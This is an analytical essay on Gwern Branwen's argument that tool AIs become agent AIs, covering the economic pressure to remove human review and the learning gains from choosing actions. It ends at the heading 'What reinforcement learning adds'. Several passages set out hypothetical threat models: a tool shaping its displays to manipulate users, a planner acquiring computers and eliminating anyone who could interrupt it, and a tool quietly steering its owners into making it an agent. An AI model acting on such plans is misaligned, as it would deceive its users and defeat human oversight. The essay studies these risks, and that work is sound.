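# Gwern Branwen's argument that tool AIs become agent AIs

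## The proposal that AI should advise and not act

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) is an essay on AI safety by Gwern Branwen, published on Gwern.net. It discusses a proposal to get the benefits of very capable AI without the danger by building systems that only work out answers and leave every action to people. Gwern thinks this arrangement won't last, because systems that act on their own are worth more to their users and, less obviously, because the freedom to choose actions makes a system better at learning and reasoning. The proposal and most of the early objections to it date from 2011 to 2014, and the essay is hard to follow without knowing them.

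### Tools, oracles and agents

A tool AI computes answers or plans and displays them, and a person then acts on them or ignores them. One of Gwern's examples is a program that learns from chemical structures labelled by whether they proved to be useful drugs, and then classifies new structures the same way. Doctors still run the trials and decide what to give patients. An agent AI chooses actions and carries them out itself to achieve an objective, as a trading program does when it places its own orders within microseconds. A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve or perform each action before it takes effect.

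An oracle AI, like a tool, only answers questions, but writers on the subject often imagine it as having the goal of answering well. This goal creates a risk because a system built to maximise its score could steer its users towards easy questions, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Gwern calls oracles mostly hypothetical, since it is unclear how anyone would write down such a goal.

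In supervised learning, a system trains on a fixed set of examples to predict the right output, as the drug classifier does. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, and the training strengthens those that earn reward. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, was trained both ways. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, and then it played against itself, with victory as the reward.

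The distinction between tool and agent is easily confused with the one between supervised and reinforcement learning. The first concerns who carries out a system's output, and the second concerns how the system learned. A Go program trained by reinforcement learning through self-play is still used as a tool if it only prints a recommended move. The proposal as Gwern describes it restricts both learning and action, so that the AI learns only from data it is given and has no means of affecting the outside world. Holden Karnofsky's version, which Gwern quotes at length, restricts only action.

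### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, when he explained why he would not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to have a utility function, a single score that the machine tries to make as high as possible, and it wanted to work out a "Friendly" function that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, thought this close to hopeless. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct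 them along the way. He also thought that the institute had overlooked something safer. (Gwern's essay dates the post to May 2013. It appeared on 11 May 2012.)

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps plans routes far better than its users do, but Karnofsky wrote that it has no single quantity that it tries to maximise and "no reason to try to 'trick' me".

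Karnofsky then stated the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise a quantity that the user wants to be high, given the existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make the quantity high in the world, so Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. He distinguished tools from oracles on the same basis, since he understood oracles to be either dangerous agents kept in confinement or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful.

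Karnofsky expected advanced AI to take this form partly because he thought practically all existing software could. IBM's Watson, for example, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also had the intuition, in which he was "not highly confident", that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them, both of which come before acting. If programmers can keep those steps separate in the code, they can leave out the instruction to execute. This would be safer because people could review a plan before anyone acted on it. They could even use a tool to see what a utility function would recommend before building an agent around it.

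Karnofsky answered some objections in advance, and two of them reappear in Gwern's essay. The first was that a tool might need to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats *D* as fixed and can recommend collecting more data if that would help. He added that developers could later let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. That is a sensible way to run a project, but it would also gradually turn the tool into an agent. The second objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

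A year earlier, the programmer Jaan Tallinn had pressed Karnofsky on safety and competition in an email exchange that followed a telephone call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discuss a few lines of pseudocode for a "Google Maps AGI", which loops through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps the best, and ends with a command to report. Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could query the predictor repeatedly and carry out whatever came back. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy to add. Tallinn also asked whether rival groups would be under enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky said yes, but thought it hardly mattered, because whoever switched on such a system first could use it to take control before rivals caught up. Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky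 and Gwern arises because Gwern pictures a market, whereas Karnofsky pictured one decisive owner who could choose to be careful.

### Replies about safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which is mostly about how much the word "display" leaves unspecified. An instruction to describe a plan's consequences to the user sounds harmless in English, but Yudkowsky wrote that even "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" was "just more English". Someone programming the instruction has to write something closer to a procedure that models the user and the universe, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the universe, and picks an explanation on that basis. A machine that follows this procedure chooses its outputs for their effect on a person's mind.

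Yudkowsky listed four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody had said how to build: the part that understands what the user wants, the model of the world, the planner, and the explainer. The pseudocode has the planner try every action, which is impossible in practice. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where the result of any sequence of moves can be calculated exactly, Yudkowsky noted that it took about thirty years to develop a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and that finding the shortest solution for every position was still out of reach. A planner for real-world problems will find a good plan rather than the best one, and which plan it finds will depend on the shortcuts in its search as well as on the user's goal.

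The explainer is harder still to build. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky's other example was a DNA sequence that, according to the system, will produce a protein that cures cancer, though no human can verify how the protein will fold. The example has aged, since software now predicts folding well, but the person checking would still be relying on a program. Making understandable, accurate reports part of the system's goal may not help. In a case Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system reports that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

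Karnofsky answered that case in the comments. He said the display routine should be a fixed procedure, with no score of its own to raise. He made this precise using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky suggested a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, while people adjusted the goal until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that the program would have nothing readable to print. AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs by summing over a vast collection of programs, and its users have no idea what the contents of those programs represent. They also can't give it a goal about the outside world, because its goals are defined over sense data.

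Yudkowsky's side of the exchange seems stronger. Google Maps is easy to read because its programmers decided how it would represent roads and travel times. A system that learns its own way of representing the world may not be, because a fixed display routine would have to translate from something that nobody designed. This doesn't show that tools are no safer than agents, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. He left open whether a planning oracle (his term for Karnofsky's tool) might be the best design, but he claimed that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

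The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the criticism to the planning process itself. In passages of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gwern's essay quotes in its footnotes, Bostrom imagines software that receives a formal criterion of success and searches for anything that meets it. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software will also plan how to search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. One plan that scores well might begin with getting more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. The danger then arises before step two, while the program is still working out what to display, so leaving out the instruction to execute *A* does not prevent actions taken in the course of finding *A*. Bostrom concluded that if agent-like behaviour may emerge unplanned in this way, it would be better to build an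 agent openly, so that its programmers can more easily see what criteria it is working to.

His scenario does need a search process that can affect the world beyond its own calculation, and the software Karnofsky had in mind did not have one. Gwern admits he found this kind of worry "mostly theoretical" until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, yet it could imitate agents well, though nobody had designed it to.

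### What Gwern added

These replies all concern whether tools are safe, and someone could accept them all and still prefer tools as the lesser risk. Gwern repeats them and adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, but the essay's own contribution is a different objection, that agents will outcompete tools.

Others had already made parts of that objection. Tallinn had raised his question about idle time, and Yudkowsky had observed that most software acts without waiting for approval, as when a car changes its fuel mix without first suggesting it to the driver. Under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 repost of the tool argument, one commenter listed driverless cars, autopilots and trading algorithms and predicted that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long". Gwern turned such remarks into a general claim and added a second.

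Gwern writes about AI, genetics, statistics and psychology. Gwern's round-up of 2016, *2016 News*, highlighted AlphaGo's rise and a "particularly surprising" group of papers in which reinforcement learning systems learned to design neural networks. These papers bear directly on the essay because they show a method for choosing actions being used to build AI.

Gwern has changed the essay a good deal since then. He added citations to a May 2019 talk about YouTube's recommendations and to Eric Drexler's 2019 report on AI services, in which Drexler argues the opposite case. He also added the remark about GPT-3 and a footnote on GPT-3 and GPT-4, in which he reports that fluent but wrong answers easily fool the human raters whose judgements OpenAI used in training. That is evidence for Yudkowsky's point about plans nobody can check, but it was not available in 2012 or 2016.

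Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools at getting things done, because a tool needs a human to carry out its advice. He argues that agents will also be better at inference and learning, because they can choose what data to learn from and how to allocate computation with the same methods they use to choose actions in the world.

"Want" in the title is a figure of speech for the pressure on the people who build and buy the software. Gwern argues that some of them will choose agents and outcompete the rest. Law, or fear of a rare disaster, may slow this down, "but the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published nine years later on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, also says that the labs are making AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

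Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had used almost the same title for a different argument. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be the most powerful thing its controller owns. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without saying so openly, either as a side effect or by getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

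Commenters objected that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to finish a limited task and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that a program can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still be one that makes it an agent. He granted that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that working out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project. How far it applies seems to depend on what a system searches over. Google Maps searches over roads, so it will never propose a change to itself, but a planner that searches over everything its owner could do might well propose one. Gwern's argument would apply even to a tool that never recommended being made an agent, so long as its owners could see what they would gain by letting it act.

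## The economic argument: removing the human from the loop

Gwern calls the economic argument the one "most commonly pointed out". He observes that people usually ask for advice because they want a result. A Google Maps user wants to reach the destination and would rather not drive. An investor wants money and can do little with a stock tip that is only good for a few microseconds. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats a tool's output as a stand-in for the result its user wants, and Gwern expects users to prefer a system that delivers the result itself.

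A person who reviews or carries out an AI's advice adds delay, costs money and makes mistakes. While the AI performs poorly, the person is still worth having because they catch its errors. As the AI improves, the person has fewer errors to catch and their delay takes up more of the total time, until they do more harm than good. Gwern concludes that people will systematically prefer agents "unless they’re considerably worse".

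The starting point holds for trades and car journeys, but less well when someone doesn't yet know what they want. Karnofsky's map user, who dislikes a route and changes the settings, is working out their preferences by looking at the options, which they couldn't do if the car chose a route and drove off.

### How one slow step limits a fast machine

The point about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up:

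speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the job, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so the speedup stays below 1/(1 − *p*) however large *s* gets.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so that *p* is 0.5. An algorithm that runs ten times faster makes the whole decision 1.8 times faster, and one that runs a hundred times faster makes it 1.98 times faster. No improvement will get it past two, and a rival with no overseer has no such limit. (Gwern also writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The exact figure is 1/0.9, or about 11%.)

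Now take a slower job of ten hours, with nine hours of machine work and one of human review. The job can never become more than ten times faster while the review stays as it is. What the owner would gain by dropping the review depends on how fast the machine is:

| Machine | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original speed | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times faster |
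| 10 times faster | 1 hour 54 minutes | 54 minutes | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 65 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 times faster |

Few owners would accept unchecked work to save one hour in ten. In the last row, review takes nearly all of the time, and Gwern thinks an owner might then replace the reviewer with an AI, even one that is worse in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

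The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only how long one job takes, not what the human check is worth. A trader who is late loses the trade, but a law firm loses very little by waiting an hour for a partner to read a contract, because the machine can draft the next one in the meantime. The check is worth keeping if the mistakes the partner catches would cost the firm more than the partner's time. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 when faulty software sent many unintended orders. He takes this as a sign that no profitable firm in the business can have many people in its loops, but it is also a sign of how much money a missing check can cost.

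Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has measured something close to the ten-hour case among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. If so, making the agents infinitely fast would speed up those sessions only 1.25 times, while removing the waits would speed them up five times. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. The table's assumption that review takes one hour however much the machine produces now looks optimistic.

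It isn't clear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent may cost little, and the person it is waiting for may be busy with another agent. Anthropic's staff have also stayed in the loop so far, though their role has changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of their interactive sessions spent managing and monitoring agents rose from 10% to 22%. Someone who supervises a dozen agents this way is still in charge of them, but probably isn't approving each action.

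### When the human makes the result worse

Gwern also claims that keeping a person involved eventually lowers the quality of the work. His main evidence is "advanced chess", in which players consult chess programs during the game. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to several programs, but still contributed a good deal by choosing among their suggested moves. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

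Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a program can practise millions of times. Gwern's other example, airline pilots, is weaker. He doubts that pilots still make flying safer overall, since human error causes most accidents, but a count of accidents leaves out the ones that pilots prevented.

Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better. It did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, but beat both where the person was better. The losses came mostly in decision tasks, while combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. The losses are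 what one would expect if people can't tell when to overrule a machine that is usually right. However, the experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so they involved much weaker systems than today's, and most had people receiving suggestions rather than supervising agents.

Much therefore depends on which tasks people still do better. In a January 2026 interview, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory said that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable on those tasks (Axios, *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026).

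That boundary is moving fast. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often judges rated the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest public model. Even at that rate, a client who accepted everything without checking it would get inferior work more than half the time. The index doesn't test agents with a human reviewer, so it can't show whether the reviewer has become a burden on the projects where agents succeed.

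### How much people hand over

If users want results rather than advice, they will probably hand over whole tasks when they can, but the evidence from Claude's users is mixed. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. The trend then stalled. Collaborative conversations, in which the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude, made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Anthropic found in the November data that automated use dominated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

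The June 2026 edition has no new headline split, but it compares products. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in chat and the office product Cowork. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code. About two thirds of the overall gap in ratings came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when the model was the same.

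This is fairly good evidence for Gwern. Some of the apparent preference for collaboration seems to come from the chat window, and people delegate more when they have a product built for it, although people who like delegating may also be the ones who choose Claude Code. But the same report also has evidence against his argument, because people were staying involved where the work was worth most. In chat and Cowork, work conversations about the tasks of the best-paid occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as those about the worst-paid.

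Companies are also moving people into new roles. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with staff at 58 companies that use Claude. The staff reported few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around the AI. None of this contradicts Eric Drexler's claim that competition will leave strategic decisions with humans, since the figures show who carries out tasks, not who sets them.

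Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely strong incentives to build agent AIs are in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. If such systems become feasible by 2070, he thought it 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build them. The other 20% came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work. He was also wary of assuming that AI will need planning for a task because people do, since arguments of that form have a poor record.

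In a footnote, Carlsmith quotes Gwern's passage about wanting results, but his 80% isn't an estimate of Gwern's claim. On his definition, a system that only answers questions can be an agent if it plans how to answer them. He also counts it as an incentive if planning is only a by-product of the cheapest way to build a capable system. Both conditions could hold even if a person approved every action.

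### The drone prediction

Gwern made one prediction specific enough to check, which was that the Pentagon would slide towards fully autonomous drones whatever it promised about keeping a human in the decision. He wrote that the US Air Force could hardly recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operational pressure seemed to be turning those pilots into rubber stamps. He later added that by 2019 Pentagon white papers were discussing weapons that people could audit only afterwards. In 2021, he judged the prediction borne out. He cited reports that autonomous drones might have killed people in Libya, and said the Defense Department had retreated from human authorisation to principles such as being "traceable".

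The department's written policy never contained the promise. Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in US weapons since 2012, originally neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Developing such a weapon required a demanding senior review or an exemption.

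The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet this requirement by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate, and that senior officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

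The assurances that Gwern saw collapse were public statements rather than binding rules, so his prediction is a weaker test of how much pressure a real prohibition can withstand. He was still right about the direction. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

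A new command doesn't show how many weapons choose targets without a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means, so it may be hard to say when the prediction has fully come true.

### Whether law can keep tools in use

Gwern concedes that law and rare disasters may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents. Granting that they may stop it is a large concession, since he also calls the use of tool AIs a highly unstable equilibrium.

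Recent restraints have mostly limited agents without turning them back into tools. Waymo's cars drive without a human driver, and the company found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. California still barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state let them keep driving themselves elsewhere, but Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

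Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models similarly ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the September draft in training, and a revision is meant to guide development from 2027. A model that followed the code perfectly would still be an agent, because it would carry out tasks itself.

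Liability is more likely to keep a human approver, because a firm that must pay for mistakes has a reason to make someone sign off on each action. But if agents produce more than anyone can read, the approver may protect the firm in court and catch few mistakes, which is what Gwern feared was happening to the drone pilots.

An equilibrium is unstable if a small departure from it tends to grow. Gwern argues that one firm will switch to agents, gain an advantage and force its rivals to follow. That works only if the first firm does gain. If the law penalises every competitor that switches by more than the advantage is worth, nobody profits from switching, and the use of tools is stable for as long as enforcement lasts. Permanent pressure to switch therefore isn't enough to make the equilibrium unstable. In ordinary tournament chess, for example, players may not consult a program during a game,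 even though one on a phone can beat the world champion. The ban has survived some cheating because organisers enforce it.

Gwern's argument also requires either that the advantage outgrow the penalty or that some competitors be beyond the law's reach. The ten-hour example gives some reason to expect the first, since the gain from dropping the reviewer rose from 1.1 times to 12 times, and a fixed fine would not have risen with it. Legislators would have to keep raising the fine. The second seems to be the stronger reason, and it applies much more to armies than to taxis. Robotaxi companies all need California's permission to operate there, but nobody can withhold permission from Russia or China, the two rivals Gwern had in mind when he predicted that the Pentagon would give up its human controllers.

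## The performance argument: choosing actions improves learning

Gwern's economic argument includes the time a tool loses waiting for a person to act. His second argument is about intelligence. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* he claims that the best tool will be at most as intelligent as the best agent, "probably worse, and possibly much worse", because a system learns more from the same resources if it can choose what to look at, what to learn from and what to try.

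### An agent can always decline to act

Gwern begins with what he calls a "trivial proof". Take every way a system could behave and score each by how well it does the job. A tool has only the behaviours in which it reports an answer and does nothing else. An agent has all of those, because it can decline to act, and many more besides. If *T* is the set of behaviours open to a tool and *A* the larger set open to an agent, then

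best score in *A* ≥ best score in *T*

because adding options to a set can't make its best option worse.

The mathematics is fine, but developers get whatever behaviour their training produces, which may not be the best in the set. Gwern states two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploration to exceed the resources it uses. If a system spends 100 trial runs finding a method that saves one run on each later job, it saves runs overall only after 100 jobs.

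The proof also holds only if training finds the best behaviour, or something close to it. A larger set of behaviours is harder to search, and with limited data a program with fewer options often does better, which is why statisticians restrict their models on purpose. Gwern partly concedes this, saying that designs with more choices are harder to implement, may need much more computation to train, and can use data either more or less efficiently. He expects them to perform better in the end, and thinks their advantage probably grows as computers and datasets get bigger.

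The inequality also covers only performance, not the cost of building the agent or the harm it might do by acting when it should have declined. A trading firm that wants a guarantee against unapproved orders can get one from a program with no connection to the exchange, but not from a program that can place orders and is merely able to refrain. "At least as good" also allows a tie. Gwern admits that a reader could accept the proof and still think agents and tools equally intelligent, so his case depends on showing that actions help in practice.

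### Where a system can make choices

Most of the essay's evidence is a long survey of machine-learning research, which Gwern kept extending for years after 2016. He sorts it by where the system makes its choices:

- Within a single computation, a network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep working. Translation programs use "attention", a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight, to look back at the relevant words of the original sentence.
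- During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from next and how much to adjust the network after each one. It might spend more time on the examples it keeps getting wrong.
- In choosing data, a system can ask for examples that it doesn't yet have. In one experiment, an RL agent searched YouTube for the videos that would best teach a classifier.
- In designing a network, a program can choose the number and arrangement of the layers, as in the 2016 papers that had surprised Gwern.
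- In the outside world, a system can run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one. A clinical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs.

The benefit is easiest to calculate for active learning, in which the system chooses which data points to have labelled next. Suppose points on a line from 0 to 1 are "low" up to some unknown threshold and "high" beyond it, and a program must locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the points are chosen at random, the program needs about 1,000 labels before neighbouring points are typically that close together. If it can choose the points itself, it asks about 0.5 first. If the answer is "low", the threshold is in the upper half, so it asks about 0.75 next. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024.

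In general, the number of labels needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε with random points and like log(1/ε) with chosen ones. An error of one in a million takes about 20 chosen labels instead of about a million random ones. The gain comes from using each label to choose the next point. Choosing all the points in advance hardly helps, since an error of one in a thousand would still take about 1,000 evenly spaced points.

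This is a toy problem, with a single threshold and labels that are never wrong. The program also needs very little autonomy to solve it, since a person could approve each of the ten questions and lose almost nothing. Karnofsky had already said that a tool could recommend collecting more data. The example therefore counts only against tools that cannot request data beyond what they are given.

The choice of data matters for language models too. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 12, while better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Gwern's remark that a learner needs "the right data, not more data". But people had assembled and filtered those datasets, so the experiment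 doesn't show that the learner must choose the data itself.

### What a pure imitator misses

Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, which he says became as good as a professional by imitating human games. Self-play then made it superhuman, by his account, because it could explore positions and tactics that appeared nowhere in those games. He lists this example under actions in the outside world, which is odd, since AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer. Its success shows that trying things out improves learning, but not that the system has to act in the real world.

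A system that only imitates is also unreliable in situations missing from its training data. Gwern's example is the "ladder" in Go, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Good players can see how a ladder will end and don't play out a hopeless one, so a network trained on their games may respond badly when an opponent forces it into one. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their games contain few examples of how to recover from them.

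Such errors compound. Suppose an imitator slips once in a thousand moves on average, and then plays badly for the rest of the game because the positions are unfamiliar. It will make about five bad moves on average in a game of 100 moves, and about 19 in a game of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad moves, and Gwern cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell for this quadratic growth. A system that practises will reach those positions during training and can learn how to recover from them. *Guardian Angel*, a newer essay on Gwern.net, similarly attributes chatbots' "fatal errors in agentic settings" partly to "passive offline data collection".

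Exploration matters most when success is rare. Gwern imagines a dataset of random robot-arm movements, which would probably contain no successful grips, so a tool would have nothing to learn from. A robot that can vary its best attempt so far will gradually get closer to a successful grip. But a dataset of people picking things up would contain plenty of successful grips, and for many tasks people want AI to do, human examples already exist in enormous numbers.

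### Whether these are the actions people fear

Much of this has little to do with the autonomy that worries people. Attention is a weighting formula that ordinary training adjusts, and a language model can use it at every step and still only answer questions. A program that tests different numbers of layers affects nothing outside its computer. If all of this counts as agency, nearly every modern AI system is an agent, and the claim that agents outperform tools means little more than that modern systems outperform old ones.

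Gwern responds that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. There are many layers between the two, and a system can do more if it can model and control more of them. He suggests that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, is a "secret agent", since Google doubtless tests variations on its users to increase usage, and the program's advice changes the traffic it is predicting.

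Karnofsky's proposal restricts only the choices an AI makes outside the computer, and gains from choices inside it don't guarantee similar gains outside. Gwern's best evidence for gains outside is a footnote he added later about YouTube, which replaced a system for predicting the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system took account of how recommendations change what people watch later, and could "lead the users toward a different state". Influencing users in this way was good for YouTube's business, and it is much closer to what people fear from AI than choices made inside the computer.

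Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gives a reason to expect capable systems to become agents in the ordinary sense. For a very wide range of goals, he argues, the best strategy is to gather knowledge, money and other resources, use them to gather more, and pursue the goal once there is enough. Developers who select for systems that learn fast and score highly in many different environments will therefore tend to get agents, even if they don't intend to. He compares agents to cars. A vehicle that can go anywhere is usually a cheaper way to move goods than a conveyor belt along every route.

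Kokotajlo thinks that powerful non-agents are possible, but only if someone puts ingenuity and substantial resources into making them. He presents this as an empirical claim and says he has no proof. The claim also depends on what developers select for. A laboratory that wants accurate predictions of protein folding selects for success at one narrow task, so his argument gives little reason to expect an agent there.

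### The challenge from language models

Gwern wrote that a tool AI "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset" and can't improve itself. The most serious problem for his second argument is that language models later acquired a wide range of abilities by learning to predict a static dataset.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2023 that training on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, though he accepted that people would build agents and find them useful. He compared the pretrained model to a forklift. In his account, it accounts for 99.9% of the computation, and a light adapter on top turns it into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent. His reasoning is partly practical, since a model can learn from trillions of words of text but could never take in that many lessons if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.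 OpenAI's chief scientist takes a similar view. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the many other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Gwern answers this in a remark about GPT-3 that he later added to the essay. The text was written by people, who are agents, so a model that learns to predict what they would write next is learning to imitate agents. Gwern counts imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour. A commenter under *Decision transformer tool AIs are secret agent AIs* takes a middle position that seems about right. A predictor is somewhat goal-directed because it has to simulate people pursuing goals, but mostly it covers the range of what might come next. Training that reinforces the model's own successful outputs makes it more goal-directed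 and its outputs less varied.

This answer gives a good safety reason not to assume that a predictor is free of agency, but it is weaker as a defence of the performance argument. The model chose none of its data while it was learning, so its success can't be evidence that choosing helps. Kokotajlo has also granted that training a network to predict mostly produces intelligence rather than agency, though he expects agency to appear with enough training and thinks such a model is easy to turn into an agent.

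Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would make inferences without having goals. One part would build theories to explain its observations and another would use the theories to answer questions, both with estimates of their uncertainty. The system would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than as behaviour to copy, which is meant to keep it from absorbing the writers' goals. The paper was a research plan, so it couldn't show that such a system would perform as well as ordinary models. Gwern's point about active learning would also apply to it, although its users could ask which experiment would be most informative and run that experiment themselves.

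### What reinforcement learning adds

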